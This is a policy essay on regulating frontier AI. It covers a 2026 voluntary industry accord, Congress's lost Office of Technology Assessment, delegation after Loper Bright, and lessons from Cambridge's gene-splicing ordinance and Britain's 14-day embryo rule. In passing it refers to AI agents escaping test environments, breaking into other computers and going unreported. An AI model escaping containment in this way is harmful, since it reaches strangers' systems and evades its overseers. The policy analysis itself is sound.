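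Slowing down together is harder. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, sets out four ways for developers to stop work when a model shows dangerous abilities. They could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves to pause, or hire a common auditor and all stop if any model failed the auditor's tests. The law could also require them to test their models and pause if they find dangerous abilities.

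An agreement among competitors to limit what they develop may break antitrust law, which exists to stop companies from colluding at their customers' expense. AI companies have therefore asked for exemptions. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson doubts the sincerity of companies that seek both more safety regulation and permission to agree on limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. His suspicion is reasonable, since a joint slowdown could also protect the leading companies from price competition. A legal duty to pause would avoid the antitrust problem, because each company would be obeying the law instead of making a deal with its rivals.

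### The White House Accord

The federal government chose a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six executives signed the one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Elon Musk for xAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, which mainly sells the chips the others use. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

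Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text, which describes four layers of checks:

- internal controls during training and deployment, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and making sure that models do not hack other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and gets problems fixed;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls;
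- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and sees that the company acts on them.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which negotiates binding security agreements with companies, criticizes its wording. The official argues that nobody can disprove the signatories' statement that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers, and that the only thing they say they "will" do is meet. This reading is slightly too harsh, because the text also says "each of our companies are committed to doing this", but that commitment has no deadline or penalty. Business Standard's *US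 AI accord* adds that there is no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own.

The accord still has merits. It applies to training as well as released products, and its duty to prevent hacking covers almost exactly what went wrong in July. The six companies accepted outside audits within weeks of the September incidents, whereas a statute could have taken years. Legislators did not have to understand how models work, because the companies will supply the detail. According to the text, it may later make sense to turn the four layers into law. A company that has publicly endorsed outside audits will then find it harder to tell Congress that they are impossible.

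The FTC might also be able to use the accord. Federal law forbids deceptive business practices. *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited* (Jung, 2026) describes these as practices that mislead reasonable consumers to their detriment. A company that advertised an independent audit but never commissioned one could be breaking this law. But the FTC would have to show that customers were misled and harmed, and the people hurt by an escaped agent may not be customers. A company can also avoid the charge by openly changing its policy before it changes its conduct, as Anthropic did in February.

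Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, rejected the approach on 8 October. "There's just too much profit motive, too much of a collective action problem", he said, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. He wants federal officials to set safety protocols and monitor the development of frontier models, without weakening the United States in its competition with China. In the two-company game, the accord leaves the gain from rushing at 1 unless customers, courts or the FTC punish a company for breaking its promise. Schiff did not explain how federal rules would deal with a foreign company that rushes.

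Two of the signatories' companies largely agree with him about voluntary promises. OpenAI has written that AI systems that speed up AI development require "more than voluntary commitments", and it has asked for mandatory national rules. The Decoder reported that Amodei, in an essay that preceded *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for compulsory testing by qualified outsiders and for a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models. He compared this to mandatory aircraft inspections.

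Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports Ferguson's warning that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep smaller competitors out. A rule that binds only the largest developers would reduce this danger. But a company can also shape the technical detail in its own favour, by proposing tests it already passes or audits that only its existing partners can carry out. To detect this, legislators need technical advice from people who do not work for the companies.

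## The Office of Technology Assessment and what Congress knows without it

Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to have technical advisers of its own, and stopped funding it in 1995. The office grew out of members' worry about depending on the government's experts, which resembles their worry today about depending on AI companies' experts. Senator Edward Bartlett said in 1963 that committees often took advice on a research programme from the scientists who had thought of it and would spend the money.

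### How the office worked

The chair of any congressional committee could ask OTA for a study, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020). A chair could act alone or on behalf of the senior minority member or a majority of the committee. Ordinary members could not request studies themselves. OTA's board could also order a study, and the director could start one after consulting the board.

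The board had six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, plus the director, who had no vote. The board appointed the director, could dismiss him, and could issue subpoenas. Federal agencies had to give OTA the information it asked for.

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had a small staff, which Congress capped at 143 employees from 1985, and it hired contractors for expertise it lacked. Its budget grew from $2 million in fiscal year 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995. It produced about 750 publications, including full assessments, background papers and workshop proceedings. The law forbade OTA to run laboratories, so it worked mainly from existing research and expert opinion. It described Congress's options without recommending one, which suited members who wanted to make up their own minds.

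### The polygraph study and the 1988 law

In February 1983 Jack Brooks, the Democratic chair of the House Committee on Government Operations, and Frank Horton, its senior Republican, asked OTA whether lie detectors work. A lie detector, or polygraph, records a person's breathing, circulation and sweating during questioning, and an examiner infers from the changes whether the person is lying. Federal agencies gave about 23,000 tests in 1982, more than three times as many as in 1973. In March 1983 President Reagan authorised agencies to require tests when investigating leaks, and the Defense Department proposed to use them to screen people with access to highly classified information.

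The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) published *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* in November 1983, nine months after the request. A psychologist from Boston University led the research. The 12 outside advisers included other psychologists, a law professor and a trade-union official, and OTA also consulted the FBI, the CIA and the American Polygraph Association. OTA took sole responsibility for the conclusions.

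OTA declined to give one figure for the accuracy of polygraphs, because results depend on the questions, the examiner and the purpose of the test. It found some meaningful evidence that they work in investigations of a specific crime. For screening employees, it found only four relevant studies, all with serious weaknesses, and none assessed the uses the government was proposing. OTA also warned that screening might be especially likely to misidentify innocent people as liars.

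Witnesses later used these findings in the debate over private employers. At a Senate hearing in 1987, New York's attorney general cited OTA's finding that the tests wrongly labelled an average of 19% of truthful people as liars, even in the narrowest kind of inquiry (Los Angeles Times, 1987).

An error rate like this does more damage in screening than in an investigation. Suppose a company tests 1,000 employees, 50 of whom have stolen from it. If the test wrongly flags 19% of honest people, it will flag about 180 of the other 950. Even if it catches all 50 thieves, almost four in five of the people it flags will be innocent. In an investigation with only a few suspects, a larger share of those tested are likely to be guilty, so a smaller share of the accusations are likely to be false.

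Reagan signed the Employee Polygraph Protection Act on 27 June 1988. *Legal Trends and the Lie Detector* (1988) explains that the act stops most private employers from testing applicants or staff unless they reasonably suspect an employee of involvement in a theft or other loss. This rule is close to OTA's distinction between screening people and investigating a crime.

OTA was only one influence on the law. The American Polygraph Association (1988) traced the act to more than 25 years of bills and hearings, and Brooks's committee had already found the evidence for polygraphs inadequate in 1965 and 1976. Congress also departed from OTA's findings. Brooks and Horton had asked about federal testing, but the act exempts federal, state and local government. As the Los Angeles Times's *House OKs Limits on Lie Detector Tests* noted, the act also lets employers use polygraphs to screen applicants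 for security guard jobs and jobs with access to controlled drugs, although OTA had found no sound evidence for screening anyone.

Senator Edward Kennedy told colleagues on the Senate floor that an OTA study indicated polygraph examiners were wrong 25% of the time, according to the Los Angeles Times's *Senate Votes Ban on Polygraph Tests for Job Applicants*. If he meant the 1983 study, he gave them the kind of overall figure that OTA had said the evidence could not support.

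### Why Congress closed the office

Republicans, who had promised a smaller government, took control of both chambers in January 1995 and ended OTA's funding that year. Representative Ron Packard, who chaired the subcommittee on Congress's own budget, admitted that OTA had "done a good job". But he argued that Congress could get the same work from the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which answers members' questions, and from its auditor, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

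Critics also complained that the reports were slow. Robert Walker, a former chair of the House Science Committee, said they often arrived well after Congress had decided. Participants in a 2018 workshop at Georgetown University recalled that a study could take 18 months or more, partly because outsiders reviewed OTA's drafts so thoroughly.

The most damaging charge was bias. Democrats had controlled the House throughout OTA's existence, and some Republicans thought it made liberal policies look scientific. The worst dispute concerned a study of the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's planned missile defence. A paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused part of OTA's staff of setting out to discredit the programme, though it also judged OTA's quality control to be as careful as that of its sister agencies. Rush Holt, a physicist who served in the House after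 OTA closed, later replied that the technology clearly would not work as claimed and that OTA had simply said so. If he was right, OTA lost support by giving accurate advice.

OTA's defenders doubted that another agency could replace it. Senator Daniel Inouye, a Democrat, pointed out that GAO employed auditors and accountants, not scientists, and that CRS was already busy with members' requests. Representative Amo Houghton, a Republican, proposed cutting OTA's budget by about a third and moving most of its analysts to CRS. The Senate Appropriations Committee objected that this would harm CRS, and the move never took place.

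What happened after the closure supports Inouye's view more than Packard's. Congress consulted the National Academies, the country's main scientific advisory bodies, more often at first, but soon returned to about its earlier level. GAO published its first technology assessment in 2002 and had completed only 16 by 2019.

The complaint about speed is harder to answer, and it is stronger for AI. A nine-month study of Anthropic's safety policy, begun in February 2026, when the company dropped its pledge to pause, would have overlapped with at least four new versions. OTA's polygraph researchers also had existing studies to review, whereas much of the evidence about frontier models is inside the companies. A revived OTA could subpoena some of it, because Congress never repealed the 1972 act that gave the office's board that power. In 2019 the House voted $6 million to restart the office, but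 the final budget left the money out.

### Staff and fellowships

Congress has less in-house expertise than it had in OTA's last years, although one part of GAO has grown. Most of the counts below come from *Building Science and Technology Expertise in Congress* (2023) by the Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University's law school. The staff limit for members' offices comes from the Federation of American Scientists' *Creating a Science and Technology Hub in Congress*, and the total for GAO comes from its 2027 budget request.

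| Source of advice | What it does | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Members' own offices | Advise one member on every subject | Up to 18 for each House member |
| House Science Committee | Prepares hearings and bills on science | Fell by nearly 45% between 1994 and 2016 |
| Congressional Research Service | Answers questions and writes background reports | 609 in 2015, down by more than 27% since 1994 |
| Government Accountability Office | Audits and investigates federal programmes | 3,210 full-time posts requested for 2027, 10.2% fewer than in late 2024 |
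| GAO's science and technology team | Assesses technologies and advises committees | 157 in August 2023, up from 49 in 2019 |

GAO's science and technology team is the closest Congress has to a successor to OTA, and by 2023 it had more staff than OTA's old limit allowed. Dodaro (2025), then the head of GAO, told senators that the team had given Congress more than 90 technical consultations in one year. But in April 2026 a House subcommittee approved a bill to cut GAO's funding by $200 million, which would eliminate about 1,000 jobs, according to *Weakening GAO Harms Taxpayers and Decreases Accountability* (2026), a letter from POGO, a group that campaigns for government oversight. That is nearly a third of the posts GAO requested. A House attempt to cut GAO's funding almost in half failed the year before, according to a news report carried by ArcaMax.

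Fellowships bring in people whom Congress does not employ. TechCongress places technologists in members' offices, and the Horizon Fellowship sends specialists to Congress and federal agencies. Critics say these fellowships too often have links to the technology industry, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* (2026). Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Transformer that he broadly welcomes the programs but sees no reason Congress could not hire these people itself.

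People who argue that congressional staff want better advice usually cite a 2016 survey. Goldschmidt (2017) reported in *State of the Congress* that 81% of senior staffers considered access to high-quality, nonpartisan expertise within the legislative branch "very important", while 24% were "very satisfied" with it. The Congressional Management Foundation, which works with congressional offices, received 184 responses to the survey, but only 128 to 130 people answered these questions.

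The 24% figure leaves out staffers who were "somewhat satisfied", so the survey does not show that three-quarters were unhappy with the advice they had. On a similar question about the skills of staff, 15% were very satisfied and another 40% somewhat satisfied. Even fewer, 6%, were very satisfied that members had enough time and resources to understand and consider legislation. More reports would not solve that problem, and longer ones could make it worse.

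Access to expertise may have improved since. *State of the Congress 2024* (Goldschmidt, 2024) found that the share of staffers very satisfied with their access was 20 percentage points higher in a late 2023 survey than in 2022. But only 138 of roughly 2,700 people invited took part, and the foundation excluded neutral answers from its percentages, so this is weak evidence of a real change.

### What companies supply instead

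Companies with a stake in the rules have far more money for this than Congress spends. According to Transformer, Meta spent $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, Google spent $16.5 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic spent $6 million combined, for a total of $48.5 million. These figures cover lobbying on all subjects, and Meta and Google have many interests besides AI. OTA cost $22 million a year when it closed, or about $45 million in today's money. Zach Graves, who has studied how to revive it, thinks an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million.

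Much of the companies' influence comes through teaching. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says staffers come to him with no instructions beyond "my boss wants to do something on AI". Companies offer these staffers briefings, which favour the companies' views. Hammond's organisation co-sponsors a network for senior policymakers that includes trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. Staffers can learn a lot on these trips because the companies employ specialists whose salaries Congress cannot match.

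The Brennan Center gives an example of what can go wrong. Between 2005 and 2011, Congress spent nearly $1 billion on a "virtual fence" of cameras, radar and sensors that Boeing built along the border. Boeing told Congress in 2007 that it would use "proven technology", but nobody had tested the system properly. Signs of trouble were visible that year but seem never to have come up in Congress's oversight. The government cancelled the project in 2011. Without understanding radar, a member could still have asked who had tested the system and what they had found.

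It is less clear how much of this dependence comes from a shortage of staff. The Brennan Center argues mainly from interviews and cases like the fence, and it acknowledges that members relied on outside experts long before the cuts of the 1990s. Its statistics don't measure whether better-staffed legislators rely less on lobbyists or copy fewer of their drafts. In one study it cites, bills that used the language of research were 2.2 times as likely as others to get out of committee and 82% more likely to become law. But a bill can pass without being any good, and the correlation may arise because bills with strong backing attract both better research and more votes.

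There is better evidence that staff would use independent advice if they had it. In another study the Brennan Center describes, staffers of both parties trusted Congress's support agencies. Even staffers with the strongest political views trusted the agencies twice as much as outside sources that shared their views.

The AI companies also disagree with one another, so a staffer who hears from rivals can check each company's claims against the others'. This works badly where their interests coincide. For example, they may all prefer not to tell Congress how often their agents get out of test environments.

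### Delegation after *Loper Bright*

Congress can also leave technical detail to an agency, and for 40 years the courts made this fairly easy. Under the Supreme Court's 1984 *Chevron* decision, judges accepted an agency's reading of an unclear statute if it was reasonable. The Court overturned that rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what an unclear statute means. They can give weight to the agency's experience but do not have to accept its view.

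The Federation of American Scientists concludes that Congress will have to write more specific laws. This is true, but the drafter can often specify who decides a technical question instead of answering it. The Supreme Court said in *Loper Bright* that a statute may expressly let an agency define a term or fill in details. A court then checks that the agency stayed within that power and reasoned properly.

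Suppose a federal law required developers to test "dangerous models" without defining the term. An agency might interpret it to mean any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. If a developer challenged that interpretation in court, a judge with no training in AI would have to decide what Congress meant. The agency could defend its definition much more easily if the law directed it to define the covered models, listed the factors it must consider, such as training compute and test results, and required it to review the definition every year.

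The drafter of the second version needs to know that the number will change, what it should depend on and which agency can be trusted to set it, but does not need to know the right number. Vague wording is especially risky for the strongest powers, such as stopping a training run, because the Supreme Court also expects clear authorisation from Congress when an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance. *Loper Bright* concerns federal agencies and does not govern how state courts read state laws.

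If legislators delegate the detail to an agency, the agency needs the experts, and Ramzanali and Lenhart doubt that any US agency has enough of them. The European Union has dealt with this partly by having outside experts draft the detail behind the general duties it imposes.

### How much a legislator has to know

Senator Ron Johnson said of his colleagues' technical knowledge: "Most of us are Gilligan. There aren't a whole lot of professors." He meant the hapless sailor and the resourceful scientist in the television comedy *Gilligan's Island*. The R Street Institute's *Rebuilding a technology assessment office in Congress*, which quotes him, argues that nobody should expect members to have deep knowledge of every issue. Members depend on staff and support agencies for technical expertise, as they do for tax or medicine.

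This is persuasive up to a point, but members or their staff need to know certain facts to ask their advisers the right questions. A legislator who has never heard of internal use will probably write a law that applies only once a model is released, which would miss incidents like the July break-in. Anyone could learn about internal use in an afternoon without understanding how a model's weights produce its behaviour.

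Judging whether an answer is good takes more knowledge than asking the question. If a company says it has isolated its tests from the internet, a layperson can ask who checked, but only a specialist is likely to notice that many separate tests share one server. Congress needs to hire such specialists, and members need to know when to consult them.

Even good advice leaves other questions open. OTA could estimate how often polygraphs accuse innocent people, but no psychologist could tell Congress how many false accusations were acceptable to catch a thief. Research also could not settle whether the government should be allowed to use a test that was forbidden to most private employers. OTA had left privacy, ethics and constitutional rights out of its study at Brooks and Horton's request, so members had to weigh those for themselves.

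A rule on stopping AI tests involves the same kind of choice. Requiring staff to stop at every alarm will interrupt many harmless tests, but letting them wait for proof means some agents will reach other people's computers before the test is stopped. Engineers can estimate how often each mistake will happen and how much harm it will do. Legislators have to decide which mistake is worse, taking into account that a needless stop harms the company and a late one may harm strangers. Laypeople have made such decisions before, including in special inquiries into gene splicing and embryo research.

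## Gene splicing in Cambridge and the 14-day limit on embryo research

In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked a board of residents whether Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) could safely splice genes there. In 1982 the British government asked a committee chaired by a philosopher, Mary Warnock, what scientists should be allowed to do with human embryos. Both sets of proposals became law, Cambridge's within seven weeks and Britain's after six years.

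### How gene splicing became a city matter

Gene splicing, or recombinant DNA research, moves DNA from one species into another, often into bacteria. When researchers first managed it in the early 1970s, nobody knew whether the altered bacteria could make people ill if they escaped. Biologists themselves warned of the danger, and in 1974 many postponed the riskiest experiments. In February 1975 about 150 of them met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to resume under safety rules, as Fredrickson (1991) recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*.

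The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much American medical research, issued guidelines on 23 June 1976 that ranked experiments by estimated hazard. Each rank required one of four laboratory security levels, from P1 to P4, and riskier experiments also had to use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. The NIH applied the guidelines only to research it supported.

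Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory, the second-highest containment level, with restricted access, sterilising equipment and special waste disposal. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how the plan came to the city's attention. In February 1976 the university advertised a public meeting in a local newspaper's classified pages, without mentioning gene splicing, and few people came. But several Harvard biologists thought the laboratory unsafe, and worried scientists invited a city councillor, Barbara Ackermann, to watch an internal review. After a newspaper published an exposé in June, Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who enjoyed fighting Harvard and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard to ease the parking shortage, called hearings.

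The council could act without a new state law because Massachusetts cities already had broad powers over threats to public health. On 7 July it voted 5–4 for a three-month halt. According to *Current Opinion*, published by Science for the People, a left-wing scientists' group that wanted the public involved, the halt covered only work that needed a P3 or P4 laboratory. Scheffler describes it as covering all gene splicing. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that the council extended the halt by three months. In January Vellucci asked for 90 more days and got 30, according to Dalton's *DNA, Eventually*. The halt lasted about seven months.

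### The residents' review board

City manager James Sullivan chose the members of the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. In a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976), he explained why he rejected two other designs. He decided against mixing supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because he expected the two camps to spend their time trying to persuade the neutral members. He also decided against appointing scientists, since their disagreement about the danger was the reason the matter was before the council, and he thought it would be extremely difficult to find knowledgeable ones without preconceived views.

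He instead appointed residents, including a nun, a businessman who had once been mayor, a former councillor, a structural engineer and a public health nurse. Cambridge Day, a local news site, writes that none of them had experience of biology research. That is true, but the board had more expertise than its reputation suggests. Its first chair was the city's health commissioner, and another member was a doctor certified in infectious diseases. Scheffler describes one member, the Tufts University scholar Sheldon Krimsky, as aligned with Science for the People, so the board wasn't entirely neutral either.

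Sullivan asked the board only whether research in a P3 laboratory could harm public health in Cambridge. The board could hire scientific consultants with his approval, and it could ask the universities for laboratory plans and reports from their safety committees.

The members met twice a week for four months and heard both sides, much as a jury does. Unlike a criminal jury, they put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to go ahead. The research had to be safe "beyond all reasonable doubt". No new science could literally meet that standard, and in practice the board looked for conditions under which it could accept the remaining doubt. Such a hearing also favours whoever argues better. Cambridge Day reports that the research's supporters had the more polished case, but also that the existing data supported them.

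In December 1976 the board recommended allowing the research under conditions. In its report, it left aside the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering but insisted that weighing risks and benefits was not a job for "the inner circles of the scientific establishment". The members had no grants to lose, and they wrote that the universities' possible loss of money or researchers never came up as an issue. This made them independent, but it also means they did not weigh one real drawback of banning the research.

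### What the ordinance took and what it added

The council passed the ordinance 9–0 on 7 February 1977. According to Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research*, Vellucci had first proposed a complete ban and joined the majority only after losing. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the federal guidelines binding and went beyond them.

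| Subject | Federal guidelines | Cambridge ordinance |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Researchers supported by the NIH | Everyone splicing genes in the city |
| Work in a P3 laboratory | The required strain of bacteria depends on the experiment | Always a weakened strain, certified at a level called EK2 or higher |
| Work needing stronger barriers than these | Some allowed | Forbidden |
| University safety committee | Required | Must include laboratory technicians and a resident with no tie to the university |
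| Penalty | Loss of federal money | $200 a day, and possible closure of the laboratory |

Most of the molecular biology in the ordinance came from the federal government. The NIH had already ranked experiments by risk, so the board did not have to. It decided how far up the ranking Cambridge would let researchers go. The board also added requirements of its own, several of which came from considering who would fall ill first. Laboratories had to train all their staff, test altered organisms for resistance to common antibiotics, try to detect escaped bacteria in workers' intestines, and report unusual illnesses to the city.

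The city's new Cambridge Biohazards Committee reviewed proposals and inspected laboratories. Changes to the federal guidelines, including stricter safety requirements, took effect in Cambridge automatically. But if the NIH decided that an experiment needed weaker barriers than it had required in June 1976, the committee had to review and approve the change.

The city's rules disrupted some scientists' research. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained to his university that the city forbade work that the NIH allowed. Harvard's biologists had to borrow laboratory space at MIT or leave town, and Walter Gilbert took important cloning experiments to Porton Down, a British biological warfare laboratory. Cambridge's health commissioner was unmoved and wrote that if researchers lacked organisms safe enough to use under the rules, that was "a motivation to create them".

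Experts later came to regard gene splicing as safe, so a critic can fairly say that Cambridge held up useful work to prevent a harm that never came. But the board had to decide in 1976, when biologists were still disagreeing in public. The ordinance also left a way to relax the rules. The City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (1993) let any federal amendment take effect unless the health commissioner acted on it within 60 days, though it still forbade work at the highest security level.

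Neglect did more damage to the ordinance than the scientists' opposition did. By spring 1979 the city's committee had lost so many members that it could no longer enforce anything. The council had also accidentally repealed the ordinance in 1978. The mistake came to light only in 1980, when Biogen, a new biotechnology company, asked about opening a laboratory.

Biogen wanted the rules back because it was planning to spend millions of dollars on its site, and Scheffler shows that it cared more about getting a definite answer than a lenient one. It accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, but resisted a full permit review every year. In April 1981 the council voted 8–1 for a revised ordinance with an annual inspection in place of the review, but by 1993 the city had introduced yearly permits.

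Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, argue that the strict ordinance unexpectedly helped to keep the industry there. The experience of the Genetics Institute, another young company, supports their argument. It gave up on neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules, after 200 residents came to question its plans and the city seemed ready to ban the work. But Biogen's American scientists had wanted to be near Harvard and MIT regardless of the ordinance, and some Californian firms chose their towns to avoid regulation. The ordinance probably did not attract companies by itself, though it clearly did not drive them away. Leber (2025), in *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape*, warns more generally that activists, journalists and historians have exaggerated how revolutionary the events in Cambridge were.

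### The Warnock Committee and its number

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in England in July 1978. IVF creates embryos outside the body, so researchers could study them in a dish. In 1982 the government appointed the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology (1984) under Warnock to advise on the law.

This committee's members included scientists and doctors, along with legal experts, a social worker and a theologian, according to The Biomedical Scientist's *When are we human*. They received evidence from around 300 specialists and organisations, and 695 letters and submissions from the public. *A 14-day limit for bioethics* points out that the committee never published this evidence or showed how it had affected the recommendations. Residents of Cambridge, by contrast, could watch their council's hearings.

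The members disagreed most about research on embryos. Some people hold that an embryo has the same moral status as any other human being, and others that it is only a collection of cells. Many hold a view in between, that an embryo's moral status grows as it develops. *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule* points out that this middle view does not specify where to draw a line.

The committee declined to say when human life begins, writing that answers to such questions are "complex amalgams of factual and moral judgements". *The beginning of becoming a human* describes how the committee turned instead to the practical question of how far into an embryo's development research could be justified.

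The committee recommended a limit of 14 days after fertilisation, which an American federal ethics board had also proposed in 1979. At about 14 days the primitive streak appears, a structure that precedes the brain and spinal cord, and from then on the embryo can no longer split into twins. Advice from the embryologist Anne McLaren strongly influenced the committee. But it accepted that biology alone could not determine the limit, because development is continuous and no single stage is more important than all the others. It still wanted a precise limit, to reassure the public.

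A limit set in days is useful because anyone can check it by comparing a laboratory's records with a calendar. A limit set at the moment an embryo can first feel pain would come closer to what worries many people, but scientists would have to agree on what counts as pain, and an inspector would have to test for it.

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 made the 14-day limit law and made it a crime to break it. No licence can allow a researcher to keep an embryo after the primitive streak has appeared, and the act treats the streak as having appeared by the end of 14 days, not counting any time the embryo spends frozen. A researcher therefore cannot keep an embryo longer by arguing that it is developing slowly.

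The act also created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses research within the limit. A scientist must persuade the HFEA that a 10-day experiment is worth doing, but the HFEA cannot license a 15-day experiment at all. In BioNews' *Meeting Mary Warnock*, Warnock later named the authority and the 14-day rule as the two best things her committee did.

### When the limit began to matter

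For decades the rule barely restricted researchers, because they could not keep embryos alive for close to 14 days. In 2016, according to *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies*, an American team and a British team grew embryos almost to the limit and then ended their experiments.

British law obliged the British team to stop. The American team also stopped, even though, as the Baker Institute's *The Warnock Report and International Human Embryo Research Policies* notes, the United States had never made the limit law. This is good evidence that scientists can keep to a shared limit without a statute. But they had strong professional reasons to keep to this one, since journals and other researchers follow international standards, and a scientist who broke the rule might have struggled to publish the results.

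Pressure to extend the limit has grown since. Robin Lovell-Badge, a stem-cell scientist at London's Crick Institute, says many birth defects probably begin between days 14 and 28, a period researchers have been unable to study. He chaired the group that wrote the 2021 international guidelines relaxing the limit. 444's *Egy nemzetközi tudóscsoport új irányelveivel évtizedes akadály hárulhat el az őssejtkutatás elől* (2021), a Hungarian news report, also quotes Marcy Darnovsky of the Center for Genetics and Society, who objected that the guidelines set no new end point. In 2024 the HFEA recommended extending the limit to 28 days, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*.

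By then the limit had stood in British law for 34 years. Only the last eight are much of a test of its strength, because hardly anyone had a reason to break it before 2016. Those years show the value of keeping the outer limit in the statute, because the regulator had come to favour a longer period but could only ask Parliament to change the law.

Scientists can now use stem cells to grow structures that resemble embryos, without an egg or sperm. Since there is no fertilisation, there is no obvious day from which to start the 14-day count.

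### Drafting lessons

A legislature can use a number that only roughly measures what concerns it, as long as outsiders can check the number and someone watches for loopholes. Both laws did this. A Cambridge inspector could check whether a laboratory met the P3 standard without knowing how likely its bacteria were to cause disease.

Sullivan's letter shows that when experts disagree, choosing the experts can amount to choosing the answer, so it helps to separate what they know from what the public must decide. In Cambridge, the NIH's scientists ranked the experiments and the residents decided how much risk a crowded city should accept. In Britain, embryologists could say when the primitive streak forms, but their training gave them no special authority on how much respect an embryo deserves. The two kinds of question are never completely separate. The NIH had to judge what risk was acceptable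 when it matched barriers to hazards, and Cambridge accepted most of those judgements by adopting the guidelines.

Drafters should leave the part of a law that will go out of date fastest to a body that can revise it, but they should also decide what happens if that body does nothing. In 1977, Cambridge kept the stricter rule if its committee said nothing, but by 1993 the new federal rule took effect if the commissioner said nothing. The 1993 ordinance would also keep the last version of the NIH guidelines in force in Cambridge if the NIH abolished them. A state that bases its AI law on a federal standard could copy that clause in one sentence. To avoid ending up like Cambridge in 1979, it would also need to fund and staff its own committee.

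### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Cambridge learned about Harvard's plan because professors argued about it openly and the building work required a public meeting. Frontier AI developers, however, can train and use a model for months before outsiders know it exists. California says its subpoena to OpenAI mostly produced material that was already public. A citizens' board that could only request documents would probably have received less.

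Money mattered less in Cambridge at first, because the laboratories belonged to universities. Vellucci changed his mind once companies arrived, offering jobs and taxes. The head of the Genetics Institute recalled that in a private meeting in 1982 Vellucci promised to "roast" him at the public hearing, then added "don't worry I want you here". Frontier AI developers can offer a government far more than those companies could, and they have more to spend on persuading it.

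Lawmakers also had time to regulate both gene splicing and embryo research. Cambridge could stop the riskiest work for seven months while its board studied it, and Britain could spend six years turning a report into law because no laboratory was close to the 14-day limit. If an AI law took that long, several new generations of models would be released before it passed.

In 1977, people already worried about rivals elsewhere. Ackermann, who steered the ordinance through the council, warned that scientists barred from their laboratories would work "in their basements in Belmont", a nearby town. Gilbert's trip to Porton Down shows that scientists could take their research across an ocean to escape a local rule. The problem was smaller for embryo research because many countries adopted a similar limit and none stood to gain much economic or military power by ignoring it. Governments expect AI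 to bring such power, so a limit on AI that only one country adopts will be harder to defend.

The most serious difference is that AI has no agreed measure of danger. The NIH's ranking of experiments was also partly guesswork, and its drafters admitted that they knew little, so the NIH started with strong barriers and lowered them only when evidence showed that the risk was smaller. Legislators could do the same with AI, but they would first need a scale that most specialists accept. Schuett and colleagues judged in 2024 that tests for dangerous abilities were far from rigorous.

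The 14-day rule avoided this difficulty because it marked a moral boundary, not a level of danger. A 15-day-old embryo in a dish threatens nobody outside the laboratory, so Parliament could safely choose a slightly arbitrary number. Training compute can be counted, as days can, but an AI threshold set in the wrong place could leave a dangerous model outside the law.

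## Texas's HB 1709 and California's SB 1047: regulating uses, models or companies

Before legislators can choose a threshold for an AI law, they have to decide whether the law should apply to uses, models or companies. Texas's HB 1709, which lawmakers replaced in 2025, would have regulated uses, and California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have regulated models. A proposal to regulate companies grew partly out of criticism of both bills.

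### HB 1709 and the job advertisement

Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican in the Texas House, filed HB 1709, the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in December 2024. As Fortune (2025) noted, it was mainly about discrimination by AI, whereas SB 1047 was about catastrophes. HB 1709 would have applied to any AI system that was a "substantial factor" in a "consequential decision". A consequential decision significantly affects a person's access to something important, such as a job, a loan, housing, insurance or health care, or its cost or terms. AI is a substantial factor only if the decision-maker considers it, it is likely to change the outcome, and it counts for more than any other factor.

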